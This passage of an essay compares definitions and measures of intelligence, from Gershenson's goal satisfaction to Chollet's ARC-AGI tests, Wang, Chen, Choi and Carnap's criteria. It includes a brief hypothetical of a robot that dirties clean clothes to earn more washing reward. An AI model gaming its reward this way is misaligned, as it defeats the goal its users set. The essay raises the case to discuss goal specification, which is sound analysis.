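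Finally, the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not how it got there or whether the agent uses it to plan. A designer could store the right action for every goal and every history in an enormous table, and the experimenter could recover the same model from it. Leike and Hutter confirm that a table that copies AIXI's actions for long enough also gets almost as high a Υ as AIXI. The philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind to argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care how a machine works if it can solve a huge range of problems. François Chollet, who asks how efficiently a system acquires new skills, would not consider the table very intelligent.

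## Counting the cost of reaching the goal

A table that holds the right action for every occasion may reach its goal every time, but filling it in takes resources. Gershenson's definition does not count such resources. Kurzweil's mentions limited resources, and the AI researcher Pei Wang makes their scarcity part of his definition of intelligence. But an observer who wants to account for resources still has to decide which ones to count.

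Suppose a padlock has three wheels with ten digits each. One person tries combinations at random until the lock opens, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. Another turns one wheel at a time, feeling for a click, and needs an average of 5.5 attempts per wheel, or 16.5 in all. Both open the lock, so both have a σ of 1.

### Steps saved over a blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, treat intelligence as efficient search. They wanted a measure that works for cells and tissues as well as for animals with brains, so they compare every agent with chance:

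K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the average cost at which the agent reaches its goal, and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walk with the same moves available at the same costs. The cost can be measured in seconds, joules or molecules of cellular fuel. The unit cancels, so K is just the number of powers of ten by which the agent's average cost is lower than the random walk's. An agent that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and one that reaches its goal at a hundredth of the random walk's cost has a K of 2. The person who feels for clicks has a K of log₁₀(1,000/16.5), or about 1.8. Unlike Yudkowsky's optimization power, which depends on how rare the final outcome is, K depends on the cost of reaching it.

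Before calculating K, an observer has to describe the problem as a space to search. Chis-Ciure and Levin adapt a scheme that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed for human and computer problem-solving. The observer lists the possible states, the moves between them and the moves that are physically impossible, and says how to evaluate a state and how far ahead the system can look. The observer also has to choose the baseline carefully, even for a padlock. A blind searcher who never repeats a combination needs only about 500 attempts on average, which lowers K to 1.5.

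Their first biological case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food 100 micrometres (ten cell lengths) away. Using measurements of the movement of unguided cells, they estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, while a guided cell takes about 100. K is therefore between 2.18 and 2.30. They note that another common formula for random walks would halve the random-walk time and give a K of 1.88 to 2.00, which is still about two orders of magnitude.

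K also depends on the other inputs. Covering 100 micrometres in 100 seconds seems fast for a crawling cell, and at a sixth of that speed K would be 1.4 or 1.5. The blind time is an estimate of how long a cell takes to drift 100 micrometres in any direction. Finding one particular patch takes longer, by an amount that depends on the size of the patch and of the dish.

The second case is a flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*, that can regrow its head. Barium chloride, which blocks channels that cells use to control their voltage, destroys the heads of about 83 per cent of worms within three days. Worms that stay in the solution finish growing new heads that tolerate it by day 37. In the new heads, the activity of about 2,700 of 138,026 gene transcripts has risen or fallen.

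Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of those 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new choice every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm needed about 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

Ten is an assumed value that nobody has measured, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the result for other values, with everything else unchanged.

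| Genes that must change | Time for a blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

With two genes, the worm hardly beats chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative, partly because it assumes the blind searcher already knows which 2,700 transcripts matter. If the searcher had to pick ten transcripts from all 138,026, K would be about 38. But the estimate also assumes that only one combination works, so the blind search must cover them all. If one combination in a million worked, K would fall by about 6, even though the worm's biology is the same in all these versions.

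They accept that K is only as good as its baseline. For a small piece of brain, they say, the random walk could go through connection strengths, firing rates or sequences of nerve impulses, and the choice would change the number of possible states by orders of magnitude. They see it as a merit of K that researchers must state such choices openly. That is fair, since a critic can then redo the calculation, as in the table. But the amoeba's 2 and the worm's 21 still aren't comparable, because their baselines have little in common.

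K is much more useful when two agents face the same problem. The blind cost then cancels:

K₁ − K₂ = log₁₀(τ₂ / τ₁)

If one locksmith needs 16 attempts and another 32, the first leads by 0.3 whatever anyone assumes about blind search.

A high K does not show that an agent used information to reach its goal. A ball on a slope has a high K because it reaches the bottom far sooner than a random walk would. An observer using Gershenson's definition would still have to scramble the agent's information and see whether its advantage disappears.

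### Work per nat of erased information

Another measure of what an agent uses to reach its goal is the amount of information it irreversibly erases. Information is erased when several different states lead to the same one, so that the original cannot be recovered from the result. Resetting a memory cell to 0 is an example. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that such a reset must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat per bit, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

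Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as

χ = W_causal / I_irr

I_irr is the information the agent irreversibly processes, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and W_causal is the work the agent causes in its environment. The unit of χ is therefore joules per nat.

To find W_causal, the observer adds up all the usable energy that dissipates in the part of the world the agent could have affected, then subtracts the amount that would have dissipated if the agent had been passive. Passive means that the world started in the same state but nothing flowed out across the agent's boundary. A landslide that a hiker merely watches therefore adds nothing to the hiker's W_causal.

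Suppose a thermostat switches 20 times over a ten-hour night, and the boiler burns 100 megajoules of gas that would otherwise have stayed in the main. If each switch overwrites one bit, the thermostat has irreversibly processed 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, and χ is about 7.2 million joules per nat. But the thermostat may also store a ten-bit temperature reading every second, overwriting the last one. Counting these overwrites adds 360,000 bits, or about 250,000 nats, and lowers χ to about 400 joules per nat. Fagan says that χ is relative to a boundary and a scale. In this example, the choice of which internal states to distinguish changes χ by a factor of 18,000.

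The passive baseline can also change the sign of W_causal. If the boiler would have run all night without the thermostat, the thermostat reduces the gas burned, so W_causal is negative and the thermostat would have negative intelligence by this measure.

Fagan often describes W_causal as goal-directed work, but the formula includes no goal. Someone who drops a match and burns down a forest gets an enormous score. To judge a particular task, Fagan adds a second measure:

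χ_goal = W_goal / I_irr, where W_goal = E[π_G(W_port − ΔA)]

W_port is the energy the agent puts into the environment, ΔA is the change it causes in the environment's store of usable energy, and E is an average over possible outcomes. The projection, π_G, selects the part of the result that is relevant to the goal. Fagan calls this measure "subsidiary" and the goals "externally specified", so whoever applies the measure chooses the projection. Fagan gives no rule for choosing it.

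Some goals fit the formula badly. Suppose a charger puts 100 joules into a battery, which stores 80 of them. W_port − ΔA is then 20 joules, the part that was wasted. With a worse charger, the battery stores only 60 joules and the formula gives 40. If the goal is a full battery, the formula subtracts the useful part, the stored energy, and a projection that only selects from the remainder can't recover it.

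Fagan does offer a rule for the boundary. The agent must be a connected system, and the outside may influence the inside only through the boundary, as with a Markov blanket. The boundary must also preserve the internal distinctions that the agent needs for its work. Among the boundaries that remain, Fagan picks the smallest one that maximises both χ and a companion measure, κ, the work per nat of information that the agent preserves rather than erases. (Fagan calls κ "consciousness", but means nothing about experience by it.)

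This rule would stop an observer from adding irrelevant machinery to a thermostat, because any information the machinery erased would increase the denominator without adding work. But the same boundary may not maximise both measures. A ratio of work to information also tends to be higher for small triggers. In the example above, a boundary around the switch alone gives 7.2 million joules per nat, while one that includes the sensor's memory gives 400. The rule therefore seems to select the switch, which cannot detect on its own whether the room is cold.

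It appears that nobody has yet measured χ in a real animal or machine. Fagan applies the theory to the double-slit experiment in quantum mechanics and to the measurement of black holes, but only on paper. To measure χ for a brain, a researcher would have to estimate what would have happened without the brain and count every distinction it erased. Energy use gives only an upper limit on that count. A brain that runs on 20 watts can irreversibly process at most about 5 × 10²¹ nats a second, since each nat takes at least k_B T of energy, and the true figure may be smaller by many powers of ten.

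### Knowledge and practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, charges for what a system knew at the start and what it had to learn. His concern was that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, the contribution of one task is

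value × skill × GD / (P + E)

averaged over the courses of training that the system might go through, and then over tasks. The last three terms all refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- P, for priors, is the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a share of the program's length.
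- GD, for generalization difficulty, is the share that would still be missing if one had the system's initial state and the shortest program that did perfectly in training.

All three are ratios of lengths, so the result has no physical unit.

Suppose a task's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and value and skill are both set to 1. A learner starts with 200 relevant bits and gets 400 more from practice, and the generalization difficulty is 0.4. Its score is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.67. A slower learner has to see the same material four times before absorbing it. Chollet counts information as new until the system absorbs it, so E is 1.6 and the score falls to 0.22. A third system has 900 bits built in by its designers and gets 50 from practice, with a generalization difficulty of 0.05. It scores only 0.05, although it ends up equally skilled. A table that already holds every right answer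 has a generalization difficulty of 0 and scores 0.

Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, they depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet rejects a universal scale. Someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each is worth, and he argues that for now we can meaningfully assess only the human range of tasks. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for everything we intuitively mean by the word.

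Chollet left computing time, energy and risk out of his measure. He thought information was the most useful thing to count at that stage of AI research, and noted that others could add further terms. A system that learns from three examples can therefore score very well even if it uses an enormous amount of energy.

### What the ARC-AGI tests score now

Since the formula can't be calculated, Chollet designed a test that controls for knowledge and practice instead of measuring them. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as basic counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Every puzzle has its own rule, and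 the organisers keep some puzzles secret so that developers can't prepare for them. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles.

The latest version consists of small video games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares, has at most seven kinds of action, and must find out by experiment how the game works and even what counts as winning. Each level is scored by

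S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions that the AI took and h is the number that a typical successful human tester took on a first attempt. The report caps the ratio h/a at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores 1 per cent. Without the square, an AI that took twice as many actions as a person would get half marks; with it, the AI gets a quarter.

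The Foundation chose to use the number of actions as a single proxy for data, time, computation and risk. Reasoning between moves does not count, so a program that imagines a million possible games before pressing a button is counted as taking one action.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how much had changed by November:

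| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 21 September | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |

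*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entries in the annual competition scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The winning programs are open source and can run offline.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend a lot on the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the alternative, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from turn to turn, and the software condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 98.6 per cent in the alternative. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for the earlier GPT-5.6. Which score is right depends, again, on where we draw the boundary of the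 agent. If the agent is the model plus its memory, the higher score is the right one, and it would be odd to test a person while erasing her train of thought after every move.

These results show that the best models learn unfamiliar games with very little practice in the game itself. They are weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the score leaves out everything a model learned before the test. The Foundation believes that ARC puzzles are in the training data. When Google's Gemini 3 received an ARC puzzle as a grid of numbers, it used the colour that ARC assigns to each number in its reasoning, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

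Some researchers have instead trained systems only on the puzzles. ARC Prize credits CompressARC with 20 to 34 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 without any earlier training or outside data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half gets 44 per cent on the public puzzles. GPT-6.2 solves more than twice as many, but after far more training. Chollet advises comparing learning efficiency only between systems that reach the same level of skill, so these scores don't show which of them learns more efficiently.

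### A person and a language model

GPT-6 Astra and the typical human tester make a better comparison, because both finish the games. In the set-up that preserves its reasoning, Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, and it beat that baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Once a leading model understands a game, it generally needs about as many actions as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to go on needing many more even after they could win.

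Suppose a level takes the person 50 actions and Astra 24. The Foundation's designers accept a game only if random play fails to beat any level after the first within a million steps. With a blind cost of a million steps, K is 4.3 for the person and 4.6 for Astra. The true blind cost may be much higher, but Astra's lead of 0.3 would stay the same.

Ranking them by energy use would almost certainly reverse the order. ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session of about nine games, or 12 kilojoules per game. It gives no energy figure for Astra, but the run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 each. Even if only 1 per cent of that went on electricity, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, Astra would have used about 16 kilowatt-hours per game, nearly 5,000 times as much as the brain. The person would probably also score better on Fagan's χ, since the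 person and Astra do the same goal-directed work by winning the same game. This is less certain, because energy use sets only an upper limit on how much information each erased.

Astra used less experience than the person if we count only what each gained during the game. If we also count everything learned beforehand, the person probably used less, since a large language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But Chollet counts only relevant information, and nobody knows how much of that text helps with a wordless puzzle game, or how much a childhood of stacking blocks helps.

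Which resource to count depends on what is scarce. A chemist with only enough of a rare compound for five experiments should want the assistant that needs the fewest attempts, however much electricity it uses. The designer of a probe that has to run for years on a small battery should count the energy it uses, and may accept some repeated attempts.

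## Definitions that do without a goal

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang bases a definition of intelligence on having to act before working out the best thing to do, as a space probe with a small battery often must. The definition does not score how far the system gets toward a goal. Other researchers also leave goals out, and look at whether a system predicts, generalises or passes tests of human abilities. Their complaints about goal-based definitions are often fair, but something very like a goal tends to reappear when someone tries to apply their procedures.

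### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system's knowledge is insufficient if it has no procedure that is sure to solve its problem. Its resources are insufficient if it has such a procedure but doesn't have time to run it. The system also has roughly fixed speed and memory, and new tasks on any subject can arrive at any moment, with deadlines.

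For Wang, to adapt is to use past experience to prepare for the future. He counts only changes within one system's lifetime, which excludes evolution, and judges them by the attempt, not the result. Suppose a courier has tried two ways across a river over twenty mornings, and the bridge took 20 minutes while the tunnel took 30. She settles on the bridge, but the next day an accident closes it and she arrives an hour late. Her choice was adaptive because it fitted her experience. But her σ that morning was lower than if she had taken the tunnel, so an observer who applies Gershenson's definition to that morning alone will not call the choice intelligent.

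The observer can avoid this result by averaging σ over the kinds of morning the courier had reason to expect. The two definitions then mostly agree, but they still differ if the world changes so much that every sensible lesson from the past makes things worse. In that case the courier's average σ would fall, but Wang would still call her adjustments adaptive.

Wang objects to defining intelligence by the problems a system can solve, mainly because nobody can say which problems should count. If all of them count, AI is just another name for automation. If only those that computers can't yet solve count, each problem stops counting as soon as a computer solves it. People also care how a system gets its answer, and they don't usually consider it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best. AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory, does roughly this with unlimited computing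 time.

Wang considers intelligence the opposite of a fixed ability, such as instinct in an animal or ordinary computation in a computer. An instinctive system is usually simpler and more efficient in an environment that hardly changes, and neither instinct nor intelligence helps in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence is useful where things change, but slowly enough for experience to remain a guide.

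Wang offers no fixed set of test problems, because a developer could build a system that passed them and could do nothing else. An observer could still apply the definition by giving a system the same task before and after relevant experience, with a deadline, and checking whether its behaviour changes in a way that the experience supports. A simple thermostat would fail, because it would switch at the same temperature both times. But experience can support a change only if the change should help with a goal, so the definition still depends on a goal even though it doesn't require the system to reach it. Wang's own reasoning program, NARS, stores goals and desires alongside its beliefs.

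Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked experts, including AI engineers, about nine definitions of intelligence, and Wang's was the most popular. Of 567 respondents, 58.6 per cent agreed with it, though *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives the share as 56 per cent. The survey shows that many people in the field accept the definition, but not that it picks out the right systems.

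Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept most of Wang's definition but think that success at tasks should count for more. They agree that success alone isn't enough, since a nematode worm can thrive with very simple habits if its surroundings are stable. But they describe two kinds of intelligent system that the definition might miss. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. Their example is a bee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light on overcast days, and tracking its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does one impressive thing but copes badly with the rest of life, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably eat or get dressed.

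Wang could answer the composer example. No known procedure is sure to produce a great symphony, so anyone who writes one is working with insufficient knowledge, at least while composing. The bee is a harder case. It has to learn the landmarks around its hive, but much of what makes its navigation impressive is innate, and Wang would presumably call that instinct. Someone who wants to call the navigation intelligent will probably point to how reliably the bee gets home, which is a measure of how well it satisfies a goal.

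### Predicting, and benefiting from the prediction

Some researchers define intelligence as the ability to predict. Chen considers this the most promising of six existing definitions but finds it incomplete, because it would count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. It would also give equal credit to two people who both foresee rain, even if only one takes an umbrella. Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

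This covers both quick reactions, such as jumping out of the way of a truck, and what Chen calls spontaneous prediction, which needs no outside trigger and includes making plans and revising them as new information arrives. The ability to benefit, or "gainability", is the ability to think of possible actions and put a value on the states they lead to.

Chen argues against scoring intelligence by reward alone, starting with the marshmallow experiment, in which a child who waits gets more marshmallows. If an observer scores each moment separately, the child who takes the marshmallows at once seems more intelligent. If she scores only the final result, she can't tell whether the patient child foresaw the larger reward or was lucky. Pursuing a reward can also lead to absurd behaviour. A robot that earns its reward by washing dirty clothes might dirty the clean ones so that it could wash them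 again.

An observer who scores goal satisfaction can handle most of these problems. She can choose a longer period for σ, repeat the trial to rule out luck, and check whether the child still waits after learning that waiting brings nothing extra. She can still score the robot by its goal, but she has to state that goal carefully, because the robot does well if the goal is to wash clothes and badly if it is to keep them clean.

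Chen's own procedure is useful because it tests the prediction separately from the result. The tester builds a simulated household and controls the amount of laundry, the accuracy of the forecast and the actual weather. The tester asks a robot, or a person in the same simulation, when to hang the clothes out and bring them in, then measures how wet they are.

To see why both measurements matter, suppose it rains on half of all days and two robots each predict the weather with 90 per cent accuracy on both rainy and dry days. The careful robot keeps the laundry inside when it expects rain, while the careless one always hangs it out. The careful robot's laundry gets wet on 5 per cent of days and the careless robot's on 50 per cent. A test of prediction alone would give them the same score, and a test of wet laundry alone would not show that the careless robot predicts rain just as well as the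 careful one.

The second half of Chen's definition brings goals back. A system can benefit from a prediction only if some outcomes are better than others, and a rule that gives every state a value is a utility function. Chen lets a system value something more than itself, so someone who works hard for a better family life can count as intelligent without gaining anything personally. The definition is close to Gershenson's but stricter about information, because the system has to raise its satisfaction by predicting.

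Chen concludes that today's widely used commercial AI agents are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. The claim about prediction looks wrong for the best current models. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have won ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games without predicting the effects of its moves and revising those predictions.

It is less clear whether an agent can benefit from anything if its user sets all its goals. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* records a similar dispute. One side suggests that general intelligence may require a system to pursue its own goals, which would exclude language models in principle. The other concedes that these models don't form independent goals or act unprompted as humans do. Gershenson's definition avoids the question, because an observer can assign a goal to the agent and score the agent's performance regardless of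 where the goal came from.

### Doing more with a shorter description

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, leaves out benefits as well as goals. He measures how many different things a system can do relative to the length of its description:

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

N is the number of independent outputs that the system S can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one barely helps to describe the other. C is the length in bits of the full description of S, including any data it stores. Choi calls the result intelligence density.

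A logic gate has two possible outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, so its density is log₂ 2 / 4 = 0.25. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. For a table with 10,000 7-bit entries, the density falls to about 0.0002, because the table is a hundred times as long but the logarithm of its number of outputs only doubles. Choi gives 0.00005 for this table, apparently by mistake.

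The method of long multiplication that children learn at school needs only the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits, or 800 bits in all. It works for numbers of any length. There are 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so its density is about

6.6n / 800

which keeps growing as the numbers get longer. For two-digit numbers it is only 0.017, and it doesn't overtake the logic gate until the numbers have 31 digits.

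Choi therefore cares more about how the density changes with size than about its value at any particular size. A system "knows" a subject if the number of independent outputs can grow without limit while its description stays the same length, and memorises if its description has to grow with the number of outputs. A circuit that adds numbers falls in between, because it needs more gates for longer numbers and its density stays about constant.

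Choi's counting is a little inconsistent. Choi counts two outputs for the gate but 100 pairs of inputs for the multiplication table, even though some pairs, such as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, have the same product. Counting both the same way would change the figures but not the trends.

Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that density measures the capacity that lets a system achieve goals, so nobody has to specify a goal. But a system can have that capacity and still be useless. A calculator that adds 1 to every product has as many independent outputs as a correct calculator, and its description is only slightly longer, so its density is almost the same. Choi accepts this and regards such a system as a powerful but badly calibrated generaliser.

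A source of truly random numbers is harder to exclude, because all its outputs are independent and it technically meets the criterion. To exclude it, Choi relies on whether the outputs are correct. Outputs are correct only relative to a specified subject, such as arithmetic, and giving correct answers in that subject is a goal.

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, also objects that goal-based definitions fit poorly where nobody has clearly defined an environment, a goal or a reward, as with programs that generate pictures. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. An observer chooses some judges, human or automatic, and checks whether their scores for the new examples stay within a chosen margin of their scores for the originals. If the judges can't distinguish a program's pictures from an animation studio's, the program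 is intelligent with respect to that style. The procedure is clear, but it still relies on a goal, which is to satisfy the judges.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a table. The table contains a suitable reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, so the machine only has to find the conversation so far and print the reply listed for it. It would pass Turing's test, but most people would hesitate to call it intelligent.

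Gershenson's definition counts the machine as intelligent. If its goal is to keep up a sensible conversation, its σ is close to 1. It also passes the scrambling test, because its replies depend on what the other person writes. Testing it on more topics would not rule it out, as long as the table covered them.

Choi's measure gives the opposite result. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words, the table needs 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Each reply takes about 1,300 bits, so the table takes about 10⁴⁰³ bits and its density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Choi adds that nobody could build it, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and that a single conversation beyond its range would expose it. But Ng allows a system that relies heavily on memorisation to qualify if its output fits the concept, so the machine would presumably pass Ng's test.

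Block's example is still relevant even though nobody could build the machine, because it concerns what we should say about the machine if it existed. Smaller tables of the same kind exist. Chess programs use tables that cover every position with up to seven pieces. No player can get a better result than the table in those positions, so it has a σ of 1 for the goal of playing them well.

An observer who doesn't want to call the chess table intelligent can still keep goals in her definition. She can test it with an eighth piece on the board, which the table doesn't cover. She can also penalize the table for its length, as Choi does, but then she has to look inside the system, because a table and a short program may make the same moves. Or she can attribute most of the chess knowledge to the program that calculated the table, as with an inherited habit, though the table still deserves some credit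 for using the current position.

### Tests of human abilities

A modern version of Edwin Boring's idea that intelligence is what the tests test appears in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human mental abilities. They adapt human tests to machines, give ten abilities equal weight, and count a system that scores 100 per cent as an AGI.

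| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

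Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores illustrate the method better than they describe current AI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that one advantage of the method is that psychologists drew up the structure of the list in advance, so a developer can't pass by picking only the abilities that suit a particular system. The paper also observes that the definition leaves out autonomous action and doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition also leaves out six physical or sensory abilities that are in the human model.

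Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed gets 9 points toward AGI, even if it can't retain anything new between sessions. This objection is a good reason not to take GPT-5's score to mean it was more than halfway to general intelligence. It is weaker as an objection to the definition itself, because a system with no long-term memory can't score more than 90 of the 100 points.

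The test battery also relies on goals. Every question has better and worse answers, so the battery scores success at many small goals that the testers have chosen. Wang explains that such tests work better for people than for computers because people have fairly similar innate abilities. Someone who solves more problems has probably also learned better, so the test measures learning indirectly. With a computer, the developer may simply have built or trained it for the test.

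### Carnap's four criteria

Wang and Chen both compare definitions using criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap was trying to define probability, about which people disagreed at least as much as they now do about intelligence. He called the task explication, which means replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one for scientific use. Since the everyday concept is vague, he thought we can't strictly ask whether the replacement is correct, but we can ask whether it is more satisfactory than another. He used four criteria:

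- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though the two may differ considerably. For example, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and the zoological one does not.
- Exactness: the rules for using the concept are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the concept helps scientists to state many general laws, as temperature does.
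- Simplicity: the concept is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

These criteria often conflict, and Wang points out that researchers give them different weights.

Gershenson's definition does poorly on similarity for simple devices and lookup tables, but well for animals and groups. The test battery fits educated adults closely, but it can't be given to an ant colony. Wang and Choi disagree about long multiplication. Choi uses it as his main example of knowing, while Wang considers a program that carries out a fixed method to be doing ordinary computation, the opposite of intelligence. Most people would probably agree with Wang that a pocket calculator isn't intelligent.

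The battery is the most exact in practice, because its tasks and weights are explicit. Choi's formula is less exact than it looks, because nobody can calculate in general whether two outputs are independent, and a neural network's description doubles in length if its numbers are stored in 32 bits instead of 16. Gershenson's definition is as exact as the goal and the score that the observer supplies. Wang provides no scale for adaptation. Chen's definition is clear about what counts as a benefit only in settings like the laundry simulation, where the tester decides.

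In discussing fruitfulness, Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws that connected it with anything else, and eventually discarded it. The σ of one thermostat in one house could easily be discarded for the same reason. Human intelligence tests have lasted because their scores correlate with each other and with success at school. Wang's definition has guided the design of NARS, and Gershenson's idea of satisfaction has guided the design of traffic lights, but neither has yet led to general laws. It is too early to judge Chen's and Choi's proposals, and Choi leaves the comparison of densities with people's judgements of intelligence to future experiments.

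Gershenson's and Wang's definitions do best on simplicity, since each fits in a sentence. Carnap, though, would use simplicity only to choose between definitions that were otherwise about equally good.

Carnap also found that people used the word "probability" for both how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. He thought that no broader concept covered both. The same may be true of intelligence. A chess table plays its positions perfectly but never learns, while a promising beginner learns quickly but loses every game. Gershenson's definition measures success like the table's, and Wang's measures progress like the beginner's, so an observer who cares about both should report them separately.

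The table below applies the main definitions to four systems. The thermostat is a simple one that doesn't learn, and the language-model agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the definition because its proposer gives none for that system.

| Definition | Thermostat | Ant colony | Lookup table | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
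| Gershenson: raises σ by transforming information | Yes* | Yes, if its scent trails bring in more food* | Yes, within its range* | Yes, for goals it achieves better than the baseline* |
| Wang: adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources | No, its response is fixed* | Yes, if it adapts to its own experience* | No, its ability is fixed* | Partly, as it adapts during a task even if its weights stay fixed* |
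| Chen: predicts and benefits from the prediction | No, it only reacts* | Unclear* | No, it neither plans nor values outcomes* | No, though this looks doubtful for the best current agents |
| Choi: many independent outputs from a fixed description | Computes but does not know* | Unclear until someone says what its outputs are* | No, it memorises | Yes, language models know many subjects |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult on ten abilities | No, it cannot take the tests* | No, it cannot take the tests* | No, it cannot store new memories* | Not yet in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 57% |

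## Whether dependence on an observer is a defect

A thermostat passes Gershenson's test only after an observer has chosen a boundary, a goal and a score, and somebody else could choose differently. People who object that this makes intelligence subjective may have any of three claims in mind:

- An observer has to make some choices before there is a definite question to answer.
- Once she has made them, the answer is a matter of fact.
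- The choices are arbitrary, meaning that nothing makes one better than another.

Every measurement requires someone to choose what to measure, and the result can still be a fact. An arbitrary choice would be a bigger problem. If we had no more reason to score a thermostat on keeping a room comfortable than on keeping it uncomfortable, we would learn almost nothing about the thermostat from a high score.

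### Four conditions for agency

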